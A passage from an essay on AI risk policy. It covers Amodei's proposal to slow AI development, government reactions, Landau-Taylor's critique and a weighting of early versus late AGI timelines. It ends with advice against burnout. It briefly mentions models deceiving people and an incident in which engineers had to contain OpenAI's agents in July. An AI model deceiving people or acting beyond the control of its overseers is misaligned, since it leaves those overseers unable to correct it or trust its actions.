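The evidence that people can reduce the danger is weaker than the evidence that it exists. Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. He argues that current models show what goes wrong, so "an extra year or two" of research could now greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for better security, testing and research on how models work inside. Nobody has measured how much safer a year of such work makes a system. But if Barnett and colleagues are right that developers make AI safer by finding and fixing faults, more time between generations of models should help, so their argument against doom also supports Amodei's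 proposal to slow down.

Time is useful only if companies and governments agree to take it. Amodei proposed that outside inspectors work at AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an international agreement. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him, but the American and Chinese governments did not. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

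Ben Landau-Taylor predicted something like this in 2025. He argued that when the US government becomes convinced that a technology is powerful, it develops the technology for military use, as it has for a century, so frightening officials about AI would speed up its development. He thinks the community had already sped up AI once by helping DeepMind and OpenAI get started, and he points to Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind.

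The donations and investments are documented, but how much they sped up AI is unclear. Deep learning began to win competitions in 2012 for reasons unrelated to rationalists, and large companies would have pursued it anyway, though perhaps a few years later. Landau-Taylor's argument is also about whether the response helps, not whether the danger exists. If he is right that the alarm sped up AI, powerful AI is closer than it would otherwise have been. Anyone who accepts that it is dangerous would then have more reason for urgency and more reason to distrust the people who raised the alarm.

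Events in late 2026 only partly fit his prediction. Trump refused to slow down, but his government set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and persuaded AI companies to sign a voluntary agreement on outside checks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has started working with embedded inspectors. He now wants laws that require risk assessments and audits and limit how fast AI may improve itself. He still calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", while MIRI wants one. Small steps have proved possible, but whether they are enough depends on how big the danger is.

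### Why a small chance of an early date matters

Someone can think that AGI will probably take decades and still have good reason to prepare for the possibility that it comes soon. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI becomes dangerous in 5 years, a 60% chance that it becomes dangerous in 25, and a 30% chance that this happens much later or never. Suppose also that researchers complete the same amount of safety work every year and that the danger is equally great whenever it arrives.

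One extra year's worth of work adds a fifth to everything done before a 5-year deadline, but only a twenty-fifth to everything done before a 25-year deadline. If its value falls in the same proportion, it should be weighted like this:

- 5-year deadline: 0.10 ÷ 5 = 0.020
- 25-year deadline: 0.60 ÷ 25 = 0.024

The early date is one-sixth as likely but matters nearly as much to someone deciding what to work on. People may bring it up often without enjoying the thrill or believing it is the most likely date.

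The result depends on how fast the field grows and how long research takes to help. If the field doubles in size every five years, it will complete 155 years' worth of work at today's rate before the later date. The weight of that date then falls to about 0.004, and the early date matters five times as much. But if five years is too short for any research to help, the early date's weight falls to zero, and people should plan entirely for the later one. Some work also takes many years to be useful. Training a 15-year-old in mathematics does almost nothing about a danger five years away but could do a great deal about one 25 years away.

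The calculation assumes that 10% is a reasonable estimate. If social rewards have inflated it from 1%, the correct weight is 0.002, a twelfth of the later date's weight. Even if a small chance deserves attention, showing that the chance is 10% requires evidence such as the speed of AI progress and the incidents of July.

### Urgent work at an ordinary pace

If the estimate of 10% is correct, extra work done soon is valuable, but that is not a reason for people to suspend their ordinary lives, because they usually do more work over five years if they look after themselves. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks a year completes 9,600 hours in five years. A colleague who works 80 hours a week for the first half-year, burns out, does nothing for a year and then returns to the normal schedule completes 8,640 hours, a tenth less, and may also have lost friends and judgement. Anna Salamon's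 principle about borrowing from the future therefore applies even to somebody who is sure of the early date.

Most people should not be sure of it. In the example, the 5-year deadline has a 90% chance of passing without disaster. If it does, a person who has spent their savings and abandoned their other plans will be worse prepared for whatever follows, even if AI becomes dangerous later. Harford makes a similar point about society, arguing that the most dangerous risks are those people ignore because they are worrying about something else.

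People also differ greatly in what they can do about the risk from AI. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that those who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. The engineers who had to contain OpenAI's agents in July faced a real emergency, with a known task that might take days, and had good reason to cancel their weekend plans. For a legislator with a bill before a committee, the urgency may last a year. A student who reads about the July attack on LessWrong can't help contain the agents, and may help most by finishing a degree.
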